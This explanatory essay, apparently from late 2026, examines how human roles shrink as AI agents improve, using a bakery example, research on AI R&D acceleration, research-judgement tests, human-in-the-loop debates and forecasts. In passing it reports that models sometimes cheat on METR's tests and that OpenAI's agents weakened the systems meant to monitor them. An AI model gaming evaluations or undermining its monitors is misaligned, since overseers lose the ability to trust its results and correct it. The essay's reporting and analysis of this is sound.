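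Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes across Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. A change for which an engineer typed one sentence counts the same in this percentage as one she half rewrote, so the share could stay at 88% for years while the human work behind it shrank to almost nothing.

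*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. They used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Several generations of models have come out since then, and the share has probably risen. Asking the same people again would show by how much, as long as they still meant the same thing by "fully".

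Newer models still fall short on some ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and concluded that humans remain involved even as AI automates some parts. In late November, however, the head of Google DeepMind said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Some of the difference between the two accounts may be timing or emphasis, since AI can contribute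 a lot to a new model without making the whole process measurably faster.

METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the speedup, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

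A project can run twice as fast while people still do almost half of the original work, because the work left to people limits the speed-up of any partly automated project.

### Judgement has moved more slowly

Agents can now do some research better than experienced people, provided someone has defined what counts as success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable faults in small AI models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

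Choosing which research is worth doing has proved harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

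With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the best model in August may have been barely better than chance. For the same reason, the November scores don't prove that models got worse, but they show no sign of improvement while the time horizon kept rising.

METR's November update supports the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

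A likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding them for correct answers, which is easy when software can check the answer and hard when it takes a year to learn whether a choice was good. The bakery's agent can find out immediately whether its website works, but the choice between two streets for a second shop may take several years of sales to assess.

Like the café's egg order, a poor choice of street wouldn't stop the agent, so a list of where it gets stuck would miss this limit. If the owner can base the choice on something measurable, such as the number of people who walk past before nine in the morning, the agent may do very well. Her part is then to decide whether that is the right thing to measure.

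### Rules that loosen, tighten or appear

A permission limit can stay in place through several generations of models and then disappear in a day. Legislators can remove one, as Delaware's draft bill would for the manager of a company, and so can a product team by changing a default setting. Insurers also have some influence. Malpractice cover for its AI made it easier for Doctronic to propose prescriptions without prior approval. But optional wording that took effect in January 2026 lets American insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. A bakery whose insurer adopted this wording might have to put a person back in charge of allergen labels, however accurate its agent was.

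Better models can also lead institutions to add human steps. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will require a video of an author explaining each paper submitted for 2027, though authors may still use AI. The conference's committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The previous two conferences each drew about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November.

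An agent could probably explain many of these papers well, but the video is meant to show that a human understands the work, so a better model can't make the step unnecessary. The video isn't a perfect check, since an author could read out a script that an agent wrote.

Because models sometimes cheat on its tests, METR now has several people review suspicious runs before it publishes a result.

### From doing the work to answering for it

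Many people expect the human role in a step to shrink in stages as agents improve. The person first does the work, then reviews it, then only approves it, and finally only answers for the result. For flour orders, the stages might look like this:

| Role | What the owner does | What has to be true before she moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Performing | Chooses and places the orders | The agent is competent, and checking its work takes less time than doing it |
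| Reviewing | Reads each order and corrects mistakes | Mistakes have become rare |
| Approving | Accepts or rejects each order | No rule requires her approval, and she can afford the remaining mistakes |
| Answering | Pays if an order goes wrong | |

Competence is the best supported of these conditions, at least for work with checkable results. It's less certain that checking the work takes less time than doing it. Reading a flour order takes seconds, but to review an agent's choice of premises properly, the owner might have to visit the same streets she would visit if she were choosing herself. She may then prefer to keep making the choice, even if the agent is fairly good at it.

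The owner can also misjudge whether mistakes have become rare, because she will correct fewer orders if she reads them less carefully. Planting a few errors before she stops checking orders would help her tell whether there are fewer mistakes or she is missing them.

The last move depends on other people. A regulator may insist on approval, and an insurer may cover the agent's mistakes only if a person approves its larger orders. Someone also has to be willing to take responsibility for work they haven't seen, and a cautious person might demand a high fee or start checking the work again.

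Some steps never follow this path, such as the selfie for the bank, which stays at the first stage because its whole purpose is for the owner to take it. Other steps return to an earlier stage. At STOC, an author could once answer for a paper just by putting their name on it, but now they also have to explain it.

### Should people stay in the loop?

Andon Labs believes developers can't rely on humans in the loop for safety, because agents work faster than people can check and a business that waits for a person will tend to lose customers to one that doesn't. In its view, developers should focus on building automatic controls and learning how agents behave without supervision. The company runs its shops to study that behavior.

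Mitchell and colleagues agree that agents produce more than people can review, but want developers to redesign agents around the people who oversee them. They also give two reasons why the problem could grow with each generation. People who learn a job with an agent may never develop the skills to catch its mistakes, and careless approvals may end up in the data that developers use to train the next model. Both are plausible, but neither has much direct evidence yet.

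*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, goes further and argues that risks to people rise as they give up more control. Its example is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning systems showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching and people discovered the error by cross-checking other systems. The paper defines a "fully autonomous" system as one that can write and run its own code without limits set by its developers. A bakery's agent with a prepaid card and a narrow set of tools is far from that, so someone could accept the paper's conclusion and still let the agent order flour unsupervised.

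The main disagreement is whether automatic controls are more reliable than tired people. For small purchases they probably are, because a spending limit works the same way every time. This is less clear for monitoring a very capable agent, since OpenAI's agents weakened the systems that were supposed to monitor them. The argument from competition also has limits, because a law that binds every business removes the advantage of skipping a check.

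*O-Ring Automation* (2026), by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, gives a reason to expect that some human tasks will become more valuable. The paper is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In its model, the qualities of all the tasks in a job multiply together, so one bad task spoils the whole job. A worker in the model who hands over some tasks also has more time for the rest.

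Suppose a baker divides eight hours equally among ordering, bookkeeping, baking and serving. The quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and her output is the product of the four qualities, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If an agent takes over ordering and bookkeeping at a quality of 1.5, she can spend four hours each on baking and serving. Output rises to 1.5 × 1.5 × 4 × 4 = 36, even though the agent does its two tasks worse than she did. Ignoring her wage, replacing her completely would be worthwhile only if machines exceeded a quality of 8 on every task, because she could reach 8 on any one task by spending all her hours on it.

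The effect depends on whether spending longer on a task improves the result. Extra time improves baking, within limits, but not taking a selfie. The model therefore fits steps where people contribute skill or judgement much better than steps that need a person only because of a rule. A notary may still earn a good living from steps that a rule reserves for people, because the law limits who can do the job.

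### What the forecasts mean for human roles

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier in November 2026. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

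People inside the leading companies have made only somewhat slower forecasts. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028. Both companies benefit when investors believe such predictions.

The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company. METR's figures for Anthropic show how uncertain such estimates can be. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year. It might not compound if research comes to depend on the kind of judgement that TASTE measures, or on experiments that take a fixed amount of time.

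If the forecast is right, lack of ability could largely stop limiting what agents can do at a computer before the bakery has paid off its first oven. Reviewing would change too, because an accountant who is worse than the agent at accounting will seldom catch its mistakes by reading its work. The owner would still have to say what she wants, such as whether she would prefer a second shop or a free weekend. Automating physical steps would require robots as well as better models.

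Limits on what AI is permitted to do would change more slowly than its abilities. Even if Delaware passes its bill in mid-2027, the trial of companies with AI managers might not start until that December, when AI could already be better than human managers under this forecast. An owner planning now for 2028 might therefore avoid a long contract for human bookkeeping, but should still expect to prove her identity to the bank herself.
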